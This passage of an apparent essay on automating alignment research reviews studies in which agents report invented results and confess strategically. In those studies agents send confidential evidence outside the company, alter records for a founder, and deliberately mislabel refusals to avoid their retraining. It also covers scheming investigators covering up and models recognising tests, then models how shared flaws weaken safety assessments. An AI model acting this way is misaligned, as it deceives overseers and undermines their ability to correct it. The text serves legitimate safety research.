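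An agent may even confess to further its plan. In another run, Gemini reported invented results, and the project lead caught it by comparing the model files. Gemini then reasoned that admitting it was misaligned would start an investigation large enough to stop the project.

The study also includes an agent whose concern was legitimate. In a simulated Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised the issue with management, who told it to drop it. It then tried to email outside auditors, and when that failed, it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a public question to other companies. In a follow-up with 13 models, no model itself sent confidential information outside the company in more than 3 of 20 runs.

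Excessive obedience is also a risk. When a fictional company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. An agent that does this for a founder might also help a researcher get rid of an awkward result.

Some people worry that newer models resist safety work in less visible ways. Transformer, an AI publication, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra is sabotaging safety-related tasks it doesn't like. He did not present this as a finding. But OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

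### Judges that change their labels

Lynch and colleagues found a subtler kind of interference in judge models. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction to help with either mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI models. The judge only had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

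In one version of the prompt, the judge read that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. In a second version, developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose. A third version mentioned no consequence. Each model made 90 judgements per version.

Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the correct label would have led developers to train away the refusals. The rate was 16.7% when the consequence was reversed and 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. For Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence lowered the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the question were the same each time, so an honest misreading would have produced similar rates. Some models also stated the motive in their reasoning, acknowledging the refusal and then explaining that an honest label would teach future models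 to obey harmful instructions.

The errors that remained without a stated consequence look more like ordinary disagreement. In the cases the researchers inspected, judges tended to argue that refusing a harmful order counted as compliance with some higher rule. A stricter definition mostly ruled out this argument and cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, even when the original consequence was stated. But the model now gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to choose. Missing labels are still much better for researchers than false ones, which they can't see.

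With the looser definition, giving the judges an official way to decline also helped. Most Claude judges then usually declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.

The problem also affected the auditor model that runs Petri's tests. Lynch and colleagues asked the auditor for a final label as well as a report, and Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven. When they reversed the consequence, the three models they tested made no errors in 30 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 accurately described the target's refusal in its report but labelled the target compliant, so a researcher who collected only the labels would have recorded the opposite of what happened.

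### A checklist for an agent's study

Five checks would catch much of this, though the evidence for some is better than for others.

1. Write down predictions before the run. The agent should state what it expects, how it will measure success and what result would prove it wrong, and the researcher should do the same separately. The frozen mini-papers in Anthropic's August study did part of this for the agents. Predictions of their own might have made Arcadia's researchers more aware of the expectations that misled them. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared runs with and without written predictions. Researchers should also avoid telling the agent which conclusion to reach, which may have encouraged the cheating in the blog-post run.

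2. Keep a test that the agent never sees and gets no scores from. Chen and colleagues did this with a hidden benchmark for each fault, and the improvements held up. Arcadia's held-out data was hidden too, but the leaderboard reported a score for every submission, so agents could optimise against it without seeing a single example. The final test should therefore be run once, after the agent has finished.

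3. Repeat the study independently, and change something. An exact repeat mainly shows whether a result was luck. When Arcadia repeated the blog-post run with a different Claude model, a different number of agents and no human intervention, the agents resubmitted identical text just as before. They even chose the same main piece of evidence as the first group. A repeat that changes the scoring method has a better chance of exposing a shortcut. If the agent might care about the outcome, researchers can also reverse the stated consequence, as Lynch and colleagues did.

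4. Read the raw data and the code. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first took them for false alarms because the model's explanations seemed fine. The code showed that the explanations were false, since the numbers in them differed from the ones the solutions used. Nobody can check every line, but a random sample goes a long way. If one in ten of an agent's claims is false, checking 29 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one in fifty is false, it takes 149.

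5. Use a model from another developer as the reviewer. With the original consequence and definition, the five Claude judges mislabelled between 62.2% and 85.6% of the transcripts, compared with 1.1% to 14.4% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because Lynch and colleagues chose subjects that Claude models tend to care about and didn't search equally hard for subjects that would sway the others. Models from different companies can also share mistakes. The reviewer should have a way to decline, and the prompt shouldn't mention what will happen as a result of its verdict.

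## Combining results into a judgement about scheming

After the tests, audits and transcript reviews, a developer has to decide how likely it is that the new model is scheming. This overall safety assessment may be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues want the assessment to show a low risk and to be calibrated. If it is calibrated, about one in a hundred of the models assessed as having a 1% chance of scheming will be schemers.

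### Why nobody can score the final judgement

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 300 different days can check their calibration by counting how many were wet. Judgements about scheming are hard to check this way, because a developer releases only a few frontier models a year and an honest model leaves the same record as a schemer that never gets caught. An agent therefore can't practise making these judgements the way Anthropic's agents practised weak-to-strong supervision, where a server scored every attempt.

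Even experts with plenty of evidence can be unsure what to conclude from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is probably an easier question than whether a model is scheming. METR's researchers saw a lot of confidential data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

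Planted faults can partly substitute for a score. Whoever builds a line-up like the one in Anthropic's saboteur game could grade the probabilities an agent gives, but only for planted saboteurs.

### How helpful agents could still get it wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents doing automated alignment research could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents have no hidden goals. They set aside the cases where a scheming agent sabotages the research, or where the agents find no solution and everyone knows it.

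Researchers can't safely give a new model a real chance to seize power, so they can measure its alignment only through proxies, such as honesty tests, model organisms and interpretability results. Someone then has to decide how much each result reveals about the new model, and if that decision is wrong, even a flawless experiment can support a false conclusion.

The next premise is that the evidence is correlated. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share assumptions. Two papers that use the same interpretability tool are obviously connected, but other connections are harder to see, because a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. The connections can also change suddenly. For example, many studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and they would all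 fail together if the next model learned to do so.

Finally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that many errors will go undetected, because human judgement about research is often poor. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Later experiments exposed that mistake, but a mistake in alignment research could go unnoticed until a dangerous model is released.

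The premise about proxies is hard to dispute. The premise about undetected errors needs qualifying, because developers do learn from failures that aren't catastrophic. For instance, the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. But a patient schemer would avoid such small failures, so developers may learn little about it from their experience with careless models.

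### Ten passes and one shared flaw

To illustrate the problem of correlation, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely, but they all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, the risk is much higher than it looks.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of scheming before any tests is *p* = 10%, that a schemer passes each test with probability *q* = 20%, and that an honest model always passes. If the tests are independent, the chance of scheming after *n* passes is

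p qⁿ / (p qⁿ + 1 − p)

Ten passes leave about one chance in 100 million.

Now suppose that, with probability *s* = 10%, the tests share a flaw that lets a schemer pass all of them. Perhaps every test has the same unrealistic detail, and the schemer has learned to recognise it. A schemer then passes *n* tests with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*qⁿ*, which replaces *qⁿ* in the formula.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
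|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.000001% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | Effectively zero | 1.1% |

After ten tests, the two answers differ by a factor of almost a million, even though the results are identical. With the possible flaw, nearly all the benefit comes from the first three tests. More tests of the same kind can't push the chance of scheming below

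p s / (p s + 1 − p)

which is 1.1% here. Agents can produce the next thousand tests very cheaply, but those tests are worth almost nothing.

Passing the tests doesn't show that the tests are sound, either. After ten passes, the probability of a shared flaw is about 11%, slightly higher than at the start. To lower this probability, researchers have to examine the tests themselves, for example by giving them to a model that is known to scheme and is good at recognising tests. If this reduced *s* to 1%, the remaining risk would fall to 0.11%.

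Adding a different kind of evidence can have the same effect, but only to the extent that it fails for different reasons. Suppose a set of interpretability tests also has a 10% chance of a flaw that would make it miss every schemer. If this flaw is unrelated to the one in the behavioural tests, passing many tests of both kinds leaves a 0.11% risk of scheming. If the interpretability tests have a 50% chance of being flawed when the behavioural tests are flawed, the risk is 0.55%.

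This calculation is limited because nobody knows the value of *s*, and the answer is almost proportional to it. A 30% chance of a shared flaw would leave a 3.2% chance of scheming. Still, the formula is a useful check on very confident claims. Starting from the same 10%, a developer who puts the chance of scheming at one in a million must believe that the chance of a shared flaw is below about one in 100,000, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could currently justify that.

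### Are agents' errors harder to find?

Human researchers also make correlated mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to find, and published experiments support some of these much better than others.

**Optimisation pressure.** Training rewards agents for work that looks correct, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* mentions a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which training a model not to display bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking but did not remove it. However, Anthropic's newer models write far fewer dishonest summaries of their coding work than older ones did, so training can also reduce errors. That improvement covers only dishonesty that Anthropic's tests can detect, so it does little to address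 the worry about undetectable errors.

Agents may make "alien mistakes", errors that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, language models can sometimes identify a text's author from subtle clues, and a target model might use such clues to recognise a test that seems realistic to people. The agents in the weak-to-strong study cheated in ways that the researchers had not predicted. But many of the failures in other studies are familiar from human science, such as overstating results, clinging to an early hypothesis, or repeating a noisy measurement until it gives the desired result.

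**More correlated research.** This reason has the best support. Lynch and colleagues found that the Claude judges they tested shared a bias that judges from other developers mostly lacked. Anthropic's agents settled on a few similar ideas unless people gave them different starting points. Neither experiment measured how correlated human researchers' mistakes are, so the size of the difference is unknown.

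As the volume of research grows, the evidence contains more hidden connections, and reviewers have less time for each part of it. METR's investigation at OpenAI had this problem, but it would have been infeasible without agents, so getting the evidence at all partly depends on accepting a larger volume.

A solution for superintelligent AI may depend on concepts that people can't follow, which would leave them unable to evaluate the arguments for it. Experiments have so far produced little evidence of this. Arcadia's agents wrote descriptions that their supervisors couldn't understand, but the cause seems to have been bad writing rather than superhuman insight. Wen and colleagues understood their agents' best methods well enough to explain them.

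A direct test would be to plant the same errors in studies by people and studies by agents, then count how many the reviewers find in each. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses agents to help look for them.

### Carlsmith's case for automating the research

In an April 2025 essay that Bowkis and colleagues later cited, Carlsmith accepts that research by well-meaning agents could mislead people, but thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. That would require people to be able to evaluate the research. Developers would also have to prevent scheming, or get good work out of schemers safely, and invest enough time, staff and computing power.

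Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because people are fairly good at evaluating ordinary science. New experiments expose mistakes in physics and biology, and mathematicians can check proofs. He thinks much of alignment research is similar, and that researchers have the added advantage of being able to inspect every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about whether an answer is right.

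He proposes using automated experiments to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether a technique lets physicists from other fields reproduce them with the model's help. If it does, the technique lets people evaluate research outside their expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether the technique helps people find them.

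Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work entirely on its own. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. A code review that catches only honest mistakes may be good enough if there is strong evidence that the programmer isn't hiding anything. Evidence about how an agent behaves can therefore partly make up for weak checks on its output.

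This is a good answer to the worry about errors in individual experiments, since other experiments can often expose them, but it doesn't solve the problem of combining the results. Carlsmith himself regards a safety case as partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He also accepts that there may be no second chance after a mistake in a safety case.

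Researchers still disagree about how much conceptual work the first trustworthy automated researcher requires. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it needs no major conceptual advances, only a lot of the experimental work that people already do. If he is right, people could probably combine the evidence for that first system themselves, then use the system to help with harder assessments later. Bowkis and colleagues are doubtful even about the early stages, because people are unreliable at judging correlated evidence.

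### Better metrics, oversight and generalisation

Wen, Leike and their colleagues see metrics as the main bottleneck. Better metrics would directly address the premise about proxies. For example, a test that schemers couldn't recognise would make *s* in the calculation above smaller.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that having agents optimise against metrics becomes riskier when the agents also design those metrics. A hidden flaw in a metric then affects every study that uses it. Even a good metric measures one property at a time, so someone still has to decide how much ten good scores prove together.

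Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. In one version, debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person may need to judge only the point that decides the dispute. This could help reviewers find errors in individual studies. Some of the smaller questions left to reviewers would still be difficult, such as how relevant a model organism is to the model under assessment, but the method helps as long as they are easier than the original question.

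Putting the answers back together is harder. Debate suits a logical argument, where the conclusion follows if every step is correct, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping these dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, a method borrowed from safety engineering. In the example with ten tests, the map would show that the possible shared flaw affects every result. The assessor could no longer ignore the flaw, but would still have to guess how likely it was.

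Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from these studies alone, and the score would depend on how many it got right. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to consider. But if the original papers all made the same false assumption, even a perfect summary would repeat it.

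Another approach is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill generalises to tasks that they can't. Carlsmith gives the example of training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones, to estimate how it would do on problems too hard for anyone to grade. This addresses the problem of training agents on flawed human approval. However, the generalisation to problems that people can't grade remains unverified, and a schemer could do well on every problem that they can grade and then deliberately fail on the others.

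It may be easier to test how well an agent combines evidence than to test its final verdict on scheming. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast groups of related events whose outcomes later become known. An agent that treats related events as independent would make overconfident forecasts, and a program could measure the overconfidence. They also suggest giving agents the notes from finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and comparing how the agents continue the work with what people did. Bad results on these tasks would be a strong reason not to let an agent assess scheming, though good results wouldn't show that it can.

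### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer combines such evidence in practice. One of its central claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning that its models probably don't have a serious, general misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Four narrower claims support this one:

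| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment, given this evidence |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Together, the four kinds of evidence justify "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. If, for illustration, each would miss a badly misaligned model 20% of the time and they fail independently, all four would miss it 0.16% of the time. Adding a 10% chance of a flaw that makes all four miss it raises that to about 10%. Evaluation awareness is one plausible shared flaw. It could distort both the assessment of the new models and past experience with earlier ones, which presumably came partly from similar tests.

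One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that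 Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The reviewers agreed mainly because they thought the models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they were scheming. METR's agreement is therefore decent evidence that the risk was low in July, but weak evidence that the models weren't scheming.

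That reason will stop applying as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that risk.

### When the investigator may be scheming too

Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may find mistakes in the argument, and people can check any that it reports. But its approval is almost no evidence that Claude isn't scheming, because a scheming model would also have good reason to approve.

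The same circularity affects all evidence that a possible schemer gathers. If *d* is the chance that an investigator would find a schemer when it tries to, and *c* is the chance that it would cover up what it found, the effective detection rate is

d(1 − c)

The relevant value of *c* is the probability that the investigator would cover up scheming if the target is a schemer. This may be much higher than the investigator's overall chance of scheming, because two models with similar training could easily both be schemers. If the investigator is a copy of the target, *c* could be close to 1, in which case even a very capable investigator's report of no scheming would provide almost no evidence that the target isn't a schemer.

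A weaker model that is more trustworthy can therefore be just as useful. An investigator with a 58% detection rate and a 30% chance of covering up has an effective rate of about 41%, the same as one with a 42% detection rate and a 2% chance of covering up. The weaker model must still be able to understand what the stronger one did, or its detection rate *d* falls too far.

Developers would usually trust the weaker model because it isn't capable of scheming successfully, not because they have proved that its motives are good. It is harder to establish that newer models lack this capability, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe tries to preserve trust by moving in small steps, with each model helping to assess a slightly more capable successor. But the risks accumulate, and a schemer that got through would then help to assess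 its successors. If every assessment leaves a 1.1% chance of scheming, as in the example above, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one schemer gets through in ten generations is about 10.5%.

Carlsmith considers three possibilities. The first capable research agents may not be schemers, and in April 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were. If the agents are schemers, developers may be able to detect and prevent their scheming. Failing that, developers could try to get useful research from schemers under strict controls, which he considers very dangerous and would accept only as a temporary measure. This approach would work best for experiments that people can check thoroughly. Even then, a schemer could withhold its best ideas, and checking the work it hands over won't reveal what it left out.

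An AI research assistant that may itself be scheming is most useful for finding incriminating evidence. If it reports that the target model disabled a safety monitor, a person can open the transcript and look. Developers should investigate such reports, but give little weight to a report that it found nothing, because that leaves nothing specific to check.

People and trusted weaker models can make a cover-up harder by mixing transcripts of known misbehaviour into the ones the agent reviews, without telling it which they are. If the agent misses many of these, it is incompetent or dishonest, and its all-clear deserves little weight. A schemer might recognise the planted cases and report only those, so someone also needs to reread a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. They should read the originals rather than summaries, which can lose crucial evidence even when nobody intends to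 hide it.

People should also estimate the chance of a shared flaw themselves, because changing that estimate is the easiest way for a schemer to distort the assessment. In the example with ten tests, an agent that persuaded the developer to lower *s* from 10% to 1% would cut the apparent risk by a factor of ten without falsifying any results.

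## Measuring whether the research goes faster

Agents can increase a lab's output, speed or progress. Output is the amount of work done, such as the number of experiments run or transcripts read. Speed is how quickly a team gets from a question to a finished study. Progress is how much uncertainty about scheming the study removes. A lab can gain one without the others. In the example of tests that may share a flaw, going from ten clean results to a thousand raises output a hundredfold, but the estimated chance of scheming stays at 1.1%.

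Published figures mostly measure output and speed, and none of those described here measures progress in research on scheming. Counts of code measure output, while counts of agent-hours are closer to a measure of input. Randomised trials measure speed on single tasks, and staff surveys measure speed as people remember it. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving concerns progress in capabilities.

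### A project of 100 hours

Suppose a study of scheming takes a researcher 100 hours, 60 of them on coding and running experiments and 40 on designing the study and judging the results. If agents do the coding and experiments *s* times as fast, and checking their work takes *c* extra hours, the speed-up is

100 / (60/s + 40 + c)

| Scenario | Coding and experiments | Design and judgement | Checking | Total hours | Speed-up |
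|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Agents ten times as fast | 6 | 40 | 0 | 46 | 2.2 |
| The same, with checking | 6 | 40 | 15 | 61 | 1.6 |
| The same, with half the checking | 6 | 40 | 7.5 | 53.5 | 1.9 |
| Instant agents, with checking | 0 | 40 | 15 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Instant agents, no checking | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2.5 |

The project can't go more than 2.5 times as fast, however fast the agents become, because the 40 hours of design and judgement remain. Halving the checking time would save more time than making the agents instant. If checking took 54 hours, the agents would save no time.

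The figures for the split between coding and judgement are invented, and the maximum speedup depends heavily on them. Repeating a published experiment on a new model might be nearly all coding. A study that had to work out whether a test measures scheming at all might be 80% judgement, which would limit the speedup to 1.25 times.

A good objection to this calculation is that researchers don't keep doing the same studies once experiments take less work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this increase could not have happened under a strict limit. If people spent half their time coding and every study needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding would let them finish twice as many studies, and so write twice as much code. Anthropic's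 engineers wrote eight times as much, so they must be using more code for each hour of other work.

Kwa therefore prefers a standard economic formula in which code can partly replace other work:

productivity gain = M^β

The gain is *M*^*β*, where *M* is the growth in code output and *β* is the share of time that people spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the gain is about 2.8 times. For the 100-hour project, a tenfold increase in output from the work that took 60% of the time would give a gain of 10^0.6, or about 4 times, well above the supposed limit of 2.5.

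Which figure better fits scheming research depends on whether extra experiments can replace judgement. Sometimes they can, as when a researcher doesn't know which of thirty prompts will tempt a model and has an agent try them all. But running all thirty won't show whether the model recognised every one as a test. So the search for a better lie detector could plausibly exceed the limit, but a study of what a clean result means probably couldn't.

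### Felt gains and measured gains

The best-controlled evidence on speed comes from software developers. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) repeated the study from August 2025 using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

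These results probably understate the gain, because the developers who benefited most avoided the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The timing became unreliable too, since people worked on something else while their agents ran. METR considers the new data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

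Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about both speed and value. The two differ when AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

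There are reasons to distrust these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the gain.

If people still overestimate the time they save by 40 percentage points, even large reported speedups are much smaller in reality. Someone who feels three times as fast thinks a task takes 33% of the time it used to. Adding 40 points makes it 73%, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Nobody has shown that the same error applies in 2026, and people with more practice may judge better. But the speedup people report in surveys could easily be double the real one.

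METR's own staff, who evaluate AI models, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Their result is the closest the survey comes to a figure for safety researchers. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff adjust their estimates because they know about the earlier study. Another possibility is that AI is less suited to their work, in which case scheming researchers may also gain less, because their work is similar. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR generate plenty of code they would never have written by hand, such as code to redo a statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

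### Estimates from inside Anthropic

AI companies have more data on their own staff, but the published estimates disagree. For Anthropic alone, the multiples range from below 2 to about 12.

Anthropic says its eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the growth may come from longer code, since developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for such problems, is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though Kwa says others at METR disagree.

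Anthropic's staff put the gain higher. In March 2026 their median estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold, according to Kwa. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports informal estimates of about twelvefold from staff who use the company's unreleased models.

Anthropic's surveys have also had problems. METR (2026) reviewed the one in the company's February risk report and thought it gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". It later polled 130 people on Slack for the Mythos system card, a clear improvement on earlier surveys of fewer than 20, but a larger sample doesn't correct for the difference between perceived and measured gains.

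From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, which avoids asking people how productive they feel. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of general capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

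The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument for the 80%. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

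Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during the year. In April it put the speed-up well short of a doubling and said the gains were in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In August it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the report's private version. By late September, a system card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

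AI progress can double in pace while researchers' labour speeds up tenfold. Cotra argues that capability comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by perhaps two to three times to double the total. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

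Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight, and finds that a doubling would need only 3.5 times as much labour. A doubling therefore implies that researchers are 3.5 or 10 times as productive, depending on the model, so the match between Cotra's ten and the staff's twelve is weaker support than it looks.

Most of this evidence concerns people whose main job is making models more capable. They have run into the checking problem too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. The paper calls human attention the bottleneck and describes employees building tools to keep track of their agents.

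*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) highlights another finding from the same study, that agents spend 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. Faster agents therefore won't shorten these sessions much. In a 100-minute session, an agent twice as fast would save ten minutes, and an instant one twenty. The waiting time isn't necessarily wasted, since the person may be busy with other agents.

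### Speed in the alignment studies

Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment research include some figures specific to safety. The nine agents that Wen and colleagues ran in April took five days, while the two researchers took seven. The agents were therefore only 1.4 times as fast, though they got a far better result. They also worked 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112. The agents were cheap enough that the extra hours didn't matter, but "800 hours of research in five days" is a poor guide to how long people would have needed to get the same result.

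The August study looks similar in that the agents didn't reach a good method much sooner than a person would have, but used almost no human time while searching. They took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, which is close to the eight hours people had to think of one. Chen and colleagues report an average of 8.6 hours when they exclude the three failures for which no valid human idea scored above zero.

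Preparing the search took human time. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to it. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, this could come to 2,000 items or more, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. In the 100-hour project, these hours count as design time, which the agents didn't shorten. If the failures stay the same, later searches can reuse the benchmarks, which reduces the preparation time per study. But a scheming test can't be reused once newer models have learned to recognise it.

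### Whether newer models help more

The case for automation rests on the assumption that throughput will rise as models improve, and output has clearly risen. Kwa puts Anthropic's merged code per person at 2.5 times its earlier level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. The jumps coincide with stronger models, and OpenAI's agents also improved during 2026.

It is harder to say how much of this carries over to finding hidden faults. The two Anthropic studies used different tasks as well as different models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8), so comparing them can't show how much the newer model helped. Comparing the two rounds of the hidden-objective game has the same problem, because the tools and the grading also changed.

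A cleaner experiment would give several successive models the same tools, budget and unpublished planted faults, and record the human hours spent per correct finding, including time spent dismissing false leads. Each model would also audit two sets of targets, one that never changes and one built from models of its own generation. Results on the fixed set would show whether the auditing models are improving, and results on the other would show whether they are improving faster than targets are getting harder to audit, which is the only improvement that would help a developer with its next model.

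Target models appear to be getting harder to study. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 experiment in which investigator agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

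The agents' work may also be getting harder to review, though the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the complexity of every method and found that, for all ten failures, complexity rose during the search. More complex methods did not reliably score higher than simpler ones from the same stage of a search, so some of the complexity may have been useless. In the April study, complexity rose early and then levelled off while scores kept improving. Wen and colleagues found that their agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered and removed the rest. Researchers could require any agent to do this.

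Small changes in checking time can cancel large gains in speed. Suppose the old model did the coding in the 100-hour project 10 times as fast as a person, and a new one does it 20 times as fast, which saves three hours. If the new model's work is subtle enough that checking takes 20 hours instead of 15, the whole project takes 63 hours instead of 61.

### Safety research and capabilities research

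The speed of scheming research matters partly because capabilities research is speeding up too. There are arguments on both sides about which of the two gains more from the same agents.

Capabilities researchers get better feedback than alignment researchers. They can usually score a change to a model within hours, and a change that doesn't work usually shows up as poor performance. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the tests were fixed. Harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and observing them reliably could take many such runs. Agents may also object to safety experiments, as Gemini did in simulation, and they have less reason to object to making a model better at maths.

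On the other hand, safety research may depend less on computing power. Greenblatt's formula for capabilities research is roughly

research speed-up = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

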